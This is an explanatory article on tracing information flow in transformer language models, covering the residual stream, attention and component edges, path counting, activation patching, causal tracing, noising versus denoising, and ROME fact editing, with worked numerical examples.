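# Tracing information flow from inputs to outputs in transformer models

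## How a transformer carries information from input to output

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Almost all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. It then predicts the next token from the last token's vector alone. So if a word near the start of a prompt affects the prediction, information about that word must have reached the last position as the text was processed through the layers. Tracing information flow means finding the route it took. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute.

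In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two models complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The models were a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion. Both are much smaller than the systems of 2026, but researchers still use GPT-2 as a test bed. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) ran their main case studies in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* on the same 48-layer model. The prompt does not mention Apple, so the association has to come from the model's weights. The prompt does have to supply the name Beats Music and the question of who owns it, which appear at different positions.

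### From tokens to a score for "Apple"

Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token, which gives five positions. The model looks up a starting vector $x_i^0$ for the token at each position $i$ in an embedding table of about 50,000 entries. It also encodes where each token stands, either by adding a position vector or inside the attention calculation. Every layer $\ell$ then makes the same kind of update at every position:

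$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention sublayer, which can use information from other positions, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a network that multiplies the position's own vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. In GPT-2 the MLP takes $x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}$ as its input, so it can process the information attention has just added. GPT-J computes both sublayers in parallel from $x_i^{\ell-1}$.

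After the last layer $L$, the model applies an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the vector at "by", which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

Since every update is an addition, the final vector at "by" is a plain sum: the embedding of "by", 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to write the logits as a sum over components:

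$$\text{logits} = x_N^0 W_U + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_N^{\ell} W_U + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_N^{\ell} W_U$$

Each of the 97 terms raises or lowers the score of "Apple" by a definite amount. But the terms are not quite independent, because transformers usually rescale a vector before each sublayer and again before the final projection (layer normalization), and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. A component whose own term is near zero can also matter a great deal, because it may change the input to later components.

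*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running sum passed from layer to layer the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector, so layer 30 can still read what layer 5 wrote unless a layer in between has removed it. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one gives "virtual weights", which measure the extent to which the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

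Many neurons share the residual stream's limited dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information can share the stream by occupying different subspaces, and an attention head often works with only 64 or 128 of its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some heads and neurons delete information by reading it and writing its negative, so information present in the stream at layer 10 may not survive to layer 20.

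The description so far applies to the standard design, in which each sublayer receives a fixed sum of the embedding and the earlier sublayer outputs. *Attention residuals*, which Kimi introduced in 2025, replace this sum with a learned weighted mixture. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) counts $2L+1$ separately addressable sources for the mixture, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from the same scheme. An early output may have a large weight for one later sublayer and almost none for another, so tracing information flow in these models requires including the mixing weights.

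### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. For one head, with the layer index left out, the output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

The head computes a query, $x_i W_Q$, for the reading position $i$ and a key, $x_j W_K$, for every candidate source $j$. The score for reading from $j$ is their dot product divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$. The mask $M_{ij}$ is zero when $j$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so no position can read from later positions. The remaining weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. The head then collects the value, $x_j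 W_V$, from each source, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps it back into the stream.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head's computation splits cleanly into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ occur only together and only in the attention weights, and they determine which positions the head reads from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ also occur only together, and they determine what a source position contributes once the head reads from it. These pairs are called the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

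A three-token example shows the split. Each token in "Music owned by" has a vector of two numbers, and the head has $d_h = 1$, so dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ changes nothing. The query is a vector's second number, the key is its first number, and the value is the first number minus the second. $W_O$ writes the result into the second number. The query at "by" is then 1, so its scores for the three source tokens equal their keys.

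| Source | Vector | Key | Value | Weight from "by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.665 |
| owned | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0.090 |
| by | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.245 |

The weights are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^1 = 2.72$, each divided by their total of 11.11. The head outputs $0.665 \times 2 + 0.090 \times (-1) + 0.245 \times 0 = 1.24$ and adds (0, 1.24) to the stream at "by", which becomes (1, 2.24). At "owned" the same head also has a query of 1, but the mask excludes "by", so the weights are 0.881 for "Music" and 0.119 for "owned" itself, and the output is 1.64.

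If the vector at "Music" changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1), its key stays at 2 and every weight from "by" stays the same, but its value falls to 1 and the head's output at "by" drops from 1.24 to 0.58. An attention map, the usual picture of the weights, would look identical in both cases because the weights show how much a position reads from a source, not what it reads.

### Attention edges and component edges

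Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. The embedding table, the MLP, the normalization and the final projection each act on one position at a time. Without attention, the model would have to predict the word after "by" from the word "by" alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that the simplest case, an embedding followed directly by an unembedding, can do no better than learn which words tend to follow which. Any information about "Beats Music" that reaches the last position must therefore have moved between positions in an attention sublayer.

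An attention edge is the connection by which one position reads from another in a given layer. Edges can be counted separately for each head or once for all heads in the layer. Counted once for all heads, five positions allow 15 edges per layer under the mask, including five that connect a position to itself. GPT-2's 48 layers therefore have 720 edges, of which only 192 run directly from an earlier word into "by". These are few enough to test by experiment, for instance by blocking edges and seeing how the prediction changes.

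Information can also travel indirectly, for example from "Beats" to "Music" in layer 3 and then from "Music" to "by" in layer 30. The mask limits which indirect routes are possible. "Music" comes before "is owned by" and cannot attend to it, so the vector at "Music" is the same whether the rest of the prompt concerns the owner, the founder or the headquarters. Any processing at that position that helps produce the answer therefore cannot depend on which of these is requested. The mask also makes "Music" the only position within the name that can attend to the whole name, which is why Geva and colleagues expected the critical information about a subject to gather on its last token.

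Component edges describe what happens between layers at a single position, which attention edges do not. A component edge is the connection by which the output of one head or MLP becomes part of the input of a later one. It exists wherever the earlier output is still in the sum that the later component reads. In the standard design, this means that every component has an edge to every later one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, represented a two-layer transformer as a graph of these edges. The first attention block has one possible source (the embedding), the first MLP has two, and so on up to the final readout, which has five, for a total of 15 edges. They then separated the query, key and value inputs of each attention block, which raised the total to 23. To find the edges that mattered, they replaced the vector on one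 edge at a time with its average over a batch of inputs and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

An earlier attention head can influence a later one through the later head's value, query or key input. Changing the value input changes what the later head copies, and the two heads together act like one "virtual head" that moves content in two steps. Changing the query or key input changes where the later head reads. Elhage and colleagues call these V-, Q- and K-composition. Their main example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Potter" has followed "Harry" once, the induction head raises the score of "Potter" after the next "Harry". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the identity of the token before it. The induction head's keys include this information, so a query from the second "Harry" matches the position just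 after the first. The earlier head's output thus directs the induction head to the right position, and the induction head's own value input supplies the word to copy. In the small two-layer models of the study, which had no MLPs, composition served mainly to build induction heads, and two-step copying through virtual heads contributed little. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such copying would matter more in larger models.

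### How paths multiply, and when they add up

A path is a chain of edges from an input token to the output. The method for counting paths comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks that also add each module's output to a running sum. A path can pass through each module or skip it, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths. A transformer layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP, so a model with $L$ layers has $2^{2L}$ paths even if we count only those that stay at one position, where attention is used only along the edge from that position to itself. For the 48 layers of GPT-2, this is $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. GPT-J has fewer because its sublayers run in parallel and do not feed each other within a layer. A path can therefore take attention, the MLP or neither in each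 layer, and 28 layers give $3^{28}$ paths, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

Heads and positions further multiply the number of paths. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) defines an attention path as a choice of one head in every layer. With twelve heads in each of twelve layers, there are $12^{12}$ such paths, close to nine trillion, not counting those created by skipped layers, MLPs or the choice of a source position at every step.

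It would be convenient if one could compute each path's contribution and add them all up. For linear networks this works. Let one sublayer multiply its input by 2 and the next multiply its input by 3, each adding the result to the stream. An input of 1 becomes $(1+2)(1+3) = 12$, and the four routes contribute 1 (skipping both), 2, 3 and 6 (through both). Ferrando and colleagues write out the same expansion for a two-layer transformer that has only attention, with one head per layer reduced to its value and output matrices:

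$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_{OV}^1W_U + xW_{OV}^2W_U + xW_{OV}^1W_{OV}^2W_U$$

Nonlinear components generally prevent a model's output from being split exactly into a sum of contributions from separate paths. Suppose an MLP neuron passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. If the residual stream holds 3 from the embedding and −2 from an earlier head, the neuron receives 1 and outputs 1. Given the two contributions separately, it would output 3 and 0. There is no correct way to divide the actual output of 1 between the two routes, because it depends on both arriving together. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expansion into $2^L$ paths through $L$ residual blocks is exact for linear residual networks, but leaves a remainder for others that need not vanish however many terms are added. In the paper's experiments, the remainder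 was sometimes small, with the expansion's logits pointing in almost the same direction as the model's. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) shows that the term replacing a simple two-module path uses the later module's derivative, which is a linear approximation of how that module responds to a small change. Higher-order terms are much harder to interpret.

Attention is also nonlinear, since the attention weights depend on the vectors at both ends of an edge. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all attention weights, then runs again with the weights frozen at those values. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, and the sum over paths is exact. But freezing the weights removes every influence that works through queries and keys. An induction head would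 still attend to the right position, but the analysis would not show the earlier head's role in directing it there.

GPT-2 has $8 \times 10^{28}$ possible routes through its wiring, but its output is exactly the sum of the 97 terms given above (once the final normalization is held fixed). The count of routes also does not show how many of them matter. Veit and colleagues deleted single modules from a trained image network with 54 of them. Each deletion destroyed half of all paths, but for most modules the error rate barely changed. More than 95 percent of the paths in that network run through 19 to 35 modules, yet nearly all of the training signal came through shorter paths. A language model that must retrieve one particular fact may not be as robust, but the result makes it reasonable to look for a few routes that carry a prediction without first examining all of them.

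### Present, moved, used

When researchers say that early MLPs enrich the vector at "Music" with facts about the company, they mean that the vector now holds those facts in a form that later components, or a simple readout, can extract. When they say that information flows from "Music" to "by", they mean that a difference at the first position causes a difference at the second. Claude Shannon defined information differently, as a reduction of uncertainty, measured in bits over a probability distribution. In his sense, an MLP can never add information about the prompt, because it only computes a fixed function of a vector that is already there.

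With that understood, "where is the information about Apple?" turns out to be several questions, and each needs its own experiment.

A common way to find where information is present is to apply the final projection to a vector from the middle of the network and list the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues also applied this method to the individual vectors that MLPs add to the stream. In GPT-2, they found that one of the main contributions to the vector for "Beats Music" comes from the MLP of layer 20 and has "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS" among its top tokens. The association is therefore available at the subject by layer 20, but this does not show whether any attention head retrieves it from there.

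Showing that information moves from one token position to another requires testing the connection between them. If replacing "Beats Music" with another company changes what an attention head writes at "by", while everything else the head could draw on stays the same, then the head has moved some information about the company to "by". The prediction still may not depend on that information, because a later layer may ignore or cancel it.

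Testing whether the prediction uses the information requires removing or replacing it and checking whether the probability of "Apple" changes. Blocking an attention edge tests movement and use together, since the probability can fall only if information crossed that edge and affected the prediction. Geva and colleagues distinguish this from methods that locate information. For the Beats Music prompt, they also used gradients to estimate how much each position matters at each layer. The word "owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the subject mattered until deep into the network. By the end, the last position had practically all the weight. This pattern would be expected if information about the relation moved to "by" early and information about the subject moved there late, but a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes at each point and does not track information across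 an edge.

In practice, the readout and causal tracing can identify layers that are far apart. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 two differently worded prompts about the location of the Space Needle. In the readout, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layers 3 and 2, respectively. Causal tracing, which damages the input and then tests which internal vectors restore the answer, identified layers 18 and 14.

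## Choosing prompts and a measure, and finding where the information sits

Causal tracing, which located the Space Needle's city at layers 18 and 14, is a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on one input but replaces an internal value with the one it had on another input. If the answer changes, the value carries information that distinguishes the two inputs and that the model uses. The experiment needs a behaviour to study, prompts that produce it, altered prompts that do not, and a number that measures the change. Each of these choices affects which parts of the model look important.

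### The behaviour and the prompts that show it

The behaviour should be narrow enough to have a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" rather than "Google" is narrow enough, but "knowing who owns companies" is too broad. The answer also has to come at a known position, which is a problem with models that reason at length before answering. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, avoided this problem by writing the opening of the answer for the model, so that the next token was the first digit of its estimate. This isolates the direct effect of the source's text on the estimate, but leaves out any effect through the reasoning that the model skipped.

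Most studies keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, because if GPT-2 cannot name the owner of Beats Music, there is no recall to trace. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied this filter to a tenth of CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts, and kept 652 facts. The findings then apply only to facts the model can recall, so it is worth checking whether they depend on how strict the filter is. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) first required a margin of 1.0 in favor of the right answer and a drop of at least 0.5 when the subject was damaged. Halving both thresholds raised the number of usable prompts from 256 to 512 per model and did not change the main pattern.

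Prompts differ in length, so the third token may be "is" in one prompt and part of a name in another. Researchers therefore label tokens by role, such as subject, relation or last token, and average over prompts within each label. *Trust, but Don't Verify* used seven labelled regions, including the analyst's name, the analyst's numeric claim and the output position. Labels can be read off the template if the prompts were written from one, but free text needs automatic labelling.

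Patching copies vectors position by position, so the two prompts in a pair should also have the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) built 145 such pairs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One matches "Wii MotionPlus is developed by" (Nintendo) with "Chromebook Pixel is developed by" (Google).

### What each corrupted prompt traces

The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a minimally changed version that does not. Patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the other prompt is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching finds where the model handles the landmark. If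 the two prompts differ only in whether they say "the city of" or "the country of", patching finds where the model determines which attribute of the Colosseum to recall.

Their fullest example begins "John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Only the three names change:

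| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer now | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Both the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
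| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All components relevant to the task |

The second and third rows have the same right answer but give different results. In the clean prompt, the answer is the second name in the sentence. In "John and Mary … Mary", the answer is the first name, so a head that only tracks the answer's position will show an effect. In "Mary and John … Mary", the answer is still the second name, so the same head will look irrelevant.

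Zhang and Nanda found that which heads patching detects depends on which names they corrupted. They tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model in which Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name movers, whichever measure they used, but it detected two or three of the four heads that influence where the name movers attend. When they corrupted the first two names instead, five of six combinations of corruption method and measure detected all three name movers, but none detected the four heads that influence them. Using only one of these corruptions would have missed about half of the mechanism.

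Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, because a component that responds to a small change has a fairly specific role. To confirm that a proposed set of components is complete, they recommend changing everything the task could depend on, as in the last row.

### Measuring the effect

The main candidates are the probability of the right answer, the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the entire output distribution $P$ with that of the clean run:

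$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t} P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.20 and some third token 0.20. An intervention then strengthens a head that raises the logits of all names equally, and the probabilities become 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. The probability of the right answer, "Mary", has risen by 12 percentage points, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.18. The logit difference stays at $\ln 3 = 1.10$, because "Mary" is still three times as probable as "John". If we want to find out how the model chooses between the two names, we should not count this head, and only the logit difference excludes it.

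How much a probability changes also depends heavily on where it starts. Adding 2 to the logit of the right answer raises its probability from 30 to 76 percent, but a probability of 99 percent rises only to 99.9. A component that always contributes the same amount to the logits can therefore look decisive on one prompt and negligible on another. The logit difference is close to a plain sum of what the components write into the residual stream, which is Heimersheim and Nanda's main reason for preferring it.

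Zhang and Nanda point out that probability can also fail to detect components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In the corrupted run, the probability of that name was already only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring one of them lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected both heads.

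The logit difference can mislead too. A corrupted prompt usually has its own answer, which the model predicts confidently. A patch that only damages the model pushes all probabilities closer together, which lowers the score of that wrong answer and improves the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately. The KL divergence captures changes in either direction and does not require choosing a wrong answer, but it also includes many changes unrelated to the task. Measures based only on whether the right answer comes first are poor for exploration, because all the credit goes to whichever component happens to push that answer over the threshold. Once the model has run, computing several measures takes almost no extra compute.

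To compare prompts, researchers usually rescale the measure so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to the clean run:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Say the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and that copying one clean vector into the corrupted run brings it to 2.5. The recovery is

$$\frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

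Before the patch, the wrong answer was 7.4 times as probable as the right one, and afterwards the right answer was 12 times as probable as the wrong one. The recovery of 0.75 is not a share of the information, and the recoveries of different components don't have to add up to 1. Some are negative, and some exceed 1 because the patch raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one above their level on the clean prompt.

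The formula becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the clean value is 0.5 and the corrupted value is 0.4, an accidental change of 0.3 counts as a recovery of 3. *Trust, but Don't Verify* dealt with this by capping the recovery curves at their 5th and 95th percentiles. Another solution is to drop prompts on which the corruption has little effect.

### Sweeping layers and positions

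Once the prompts and measure are chosen, the search is mechanical. The residual stream is the best place to start, because its vector at a given position and layer includes everything earlier layers have added there.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save the residual stream vector at every position after every layer, and record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
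3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the vectors of one group of positions at one layer with the saved clean ones. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Calculate the recovery and enter it in a grid with one row per layer and one column per group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and group, then average the grids over all prompt pairs.

Patching five positions one at a time at each layer of a 48-layer model takes 240 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Grouping positions by label reduces this number. The following grid contains invented values for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", where the corrupted prompt replaces "Beats Music" with another company name of the same token length.

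| Clean vectors inserted after | Subject | "is owned" | "by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 10 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Layer 20 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Layer 30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Layer 40 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Layer 48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Some of these values are known in advance, so they can be used to test the code. Restoring the whole subject at the embedding turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so the recovery must be exactly 1. Restoring "by" at the embedding must have no effect, because the word is the same in both prompts. After the last layer, only restoring the vector at "by" can change the prediction, because the model predicts from that vector alone.

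Up to layer 20, the answer depends mostly on the vectors at the subject. By layer 30, restoring the subject hardly helps, because the later layers no longer read much from it, and restoring "by" accounts for most of the recovery. The information that distinguishes the two companies has apparently moved from the subject to the last token between layers 20 and 30. Attention between these two position groups in those layers is therefore a candidate critical point, where blocking it should sharply worsen the prediction. If the information went through a relay token, the values in the relay's column should rise after the subject's begin to fall, then fall as the last token's rise. The grid cannot show which attention edges carried the information, or whether the prediction would survive without them.

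The column for "is owned" stays near zero, even though the model needs those words, because both prompts contain them and there is nothing to restore. Tracing the relation requires a second sweep with a corrupted prompt such as "Beats Music is founded by".

After sweeping the residual stream, researchers can run the same sweep on only the outputs of attention sublayers or MLPs to see where new contributions enter. Patching a single output often has a small effect, so many studies restore several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one by one and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, windows of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Layers in a window may work together, and restoring all of them also keeps corrupted information from entering between them. A peak plotted at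 layer 17 therefore reflects the effect of the entire window. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

### Causal tracing and its sensitivity to noise and measure

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) carried out the best-known sweep of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with an average probability of 27.0 percent for the right token. They added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject instead of writing corrupted prompts. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they repeated each run with ten draws. The noise reduced the average probability of the right token to about 8.5 percent. They then restored one clean vector at a time.

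Two places stood out: the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring just one of the hundreds of vectors, at the last subject token in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the 18.6 points lost to the noise. To separate the effects of the sublayers, Meng and colleagues restored either MLP or attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

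In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject but kept the later MLP outputs at that token fixed to their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLPs turn the subject's name into something that later layers can use. They proposed that these MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

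Individual prompts vary a good deal around the averages. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. Benz and colleagues traced three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location in the same model and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These are individual cases, but they suggest that tracing identifies a region rather than a single layer.

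Meng and colleagues saw similar patterns in GPT-J and a 20-billion-parameter model, although attention in the first layers mattered more there. The pattern does not hold for all later models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in the Qwen-based ones, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do.

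The method also depends on how one corrupts the input. Meng and colleagues reported that noise of only one standard deviation left too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs to measure anything. Heimersheim and Nanda, crediting Zhang and Nanda, warn that noise slightly weaker than in the original study can still let the model recover the right answer. A simple check is to keep the component found at one noise level and vary only the noise, as *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* did for its main result in a Qwen3 model.

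Zhang and Nanda kept the noise at three standard deviations and compared it with swapping the subject for another. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped subjects, and peak values were two to five times as high under noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacing the numbers gave sharper peaks than noise did, by up to a factor of four.

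Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information, because such embeddings never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on clean prompts. When another name replaces the repeated one, these heads attend just as strongly to the name that is now correct. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the values of the heads that guide their attention fully recovered the logit difference after a name replacement (a recovery of 1.04), but recovered only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens wherever a matching prompt exists.

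Even the finding about the last subject token depended on the choice of measure. With replaced subjects, the MLP effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. The evidence that the last subject token has a special role is therefore weaker than the original plots suggest, and it also needs support from other kinds of experiment.

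### Noising and denoising

Causal tracing uses denoising, which inserts clean values into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer. Noising does the reverse, inserting corrupted values into a clean run to see which ones break the answer. The two methods often find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a circuit of three components, in which C receives input from A and B, and only C affects the output.

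| Intervention | C needs both A and B (AND) | C needs only one of them (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | No effect, since B is still corrupted | Restores the answer |
| Noise A alone | Breaks the answer | No effect, since B is still clean |

The same holds for B, and patching C itself has an effect in every case. Noising therefore finds all three components in the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, while denoising finds only C in the AND circuit and all three in the OR circuit. AND structures occur when a head depends on the output of an earlier one, and OR structures when several heads can do the same job. Sometimes a component takes over only after another has failed. This self-repair makes the failed component look less important than it is.

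A slightly more realistic example is completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a two-layer model in which a head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". No other component affects the completion. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

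Noising identifies every component, because replacing either embedding, the head's output or the neuron's output with its corrupted value breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. If we restore the head's output, the neuron receives "Nobel" with a random second word and does not activate. If we restore the embedding of "Peace", "Nobel" is missing. Restoring the neuron's output works because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it, so this result does not show that the neuron produces the completion alone.

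Changing one word at a time resolves this. If the corrupted prompt is a random word followed by "Peace", restoring the head's output is enough to bring back the answer, because the prompt already contains the other half of the combination. If the corrupted prompt is "Nobel" followed by a random word, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so restoring its output changes nothing. Restoring the embedding of "Peace" does bring back the answer. So the head carries the first word and not the second. Patching single paths would show this more directly.

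Denoising therefore shows that the restored values are sufficient, given what the corrupted prompt still shares with the clean one. Noising shows that the replaced values are necessary when everything else is intact. Causal tracing is a denoising method that damages only the subject, so it can miss components that must work together and cannot reveal those that process only the relation.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to sort the edges between components in GPT-2 small. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as parts of a sum. When they removed edges to check the classification, removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and for sums the damage grew with each edge removed. In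 the task with John and Mary, the OR edges into a component almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges came from heads with different functions. The classification depends on choosing the same number of edges from noising and denoising. Otherwise, edges of one type end up in the wrong group.

Using both directions also made the circuits more complete, meaning that removing them from the model hurt its performance on the task more. It did not make the circuits better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, because that requires only one working route through each OR structure. A circuit can therefore match the model almost perfectly and still omit half of the routes the information could take.

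### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their averaged traces to decide where in the model to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, slightly alters the weights of one MLP so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. The edits work well, and Hase and colleagues tested, one fact at a time, whether this success confirms that the fact was stored where the trace had located it.

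"Does Localization Inform Editing?" reports causal tracing on GPT-J for 652 facts, each of which was also edited separately at nine different layers. Success was measured as the increase in the probability of the new, false answer, divided by the largest increase possible. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8 percent.

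One reason may be that ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for a trace to predict. But this cannot be the full explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and edits that erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The trace added most in an artificial task that imitates tracing, in which the edited model has to give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject.

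These results count against using a trace to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, and against citing a successful edit as proof that the trace was right. The trace may still be right about which vectors carry the information when the unedited model answers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the contributions of many other layers, so a fact can be changed in a layer where it was never stored. They also note that ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens, which is consistent with the averaged traces.

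Benz and colleagues examined a case that fits this explanation. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, "South" (for South Africa) becomes the top token for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is already the top token at layer 24. The edit succeeded, but the new answer does not develop the way the old one did.

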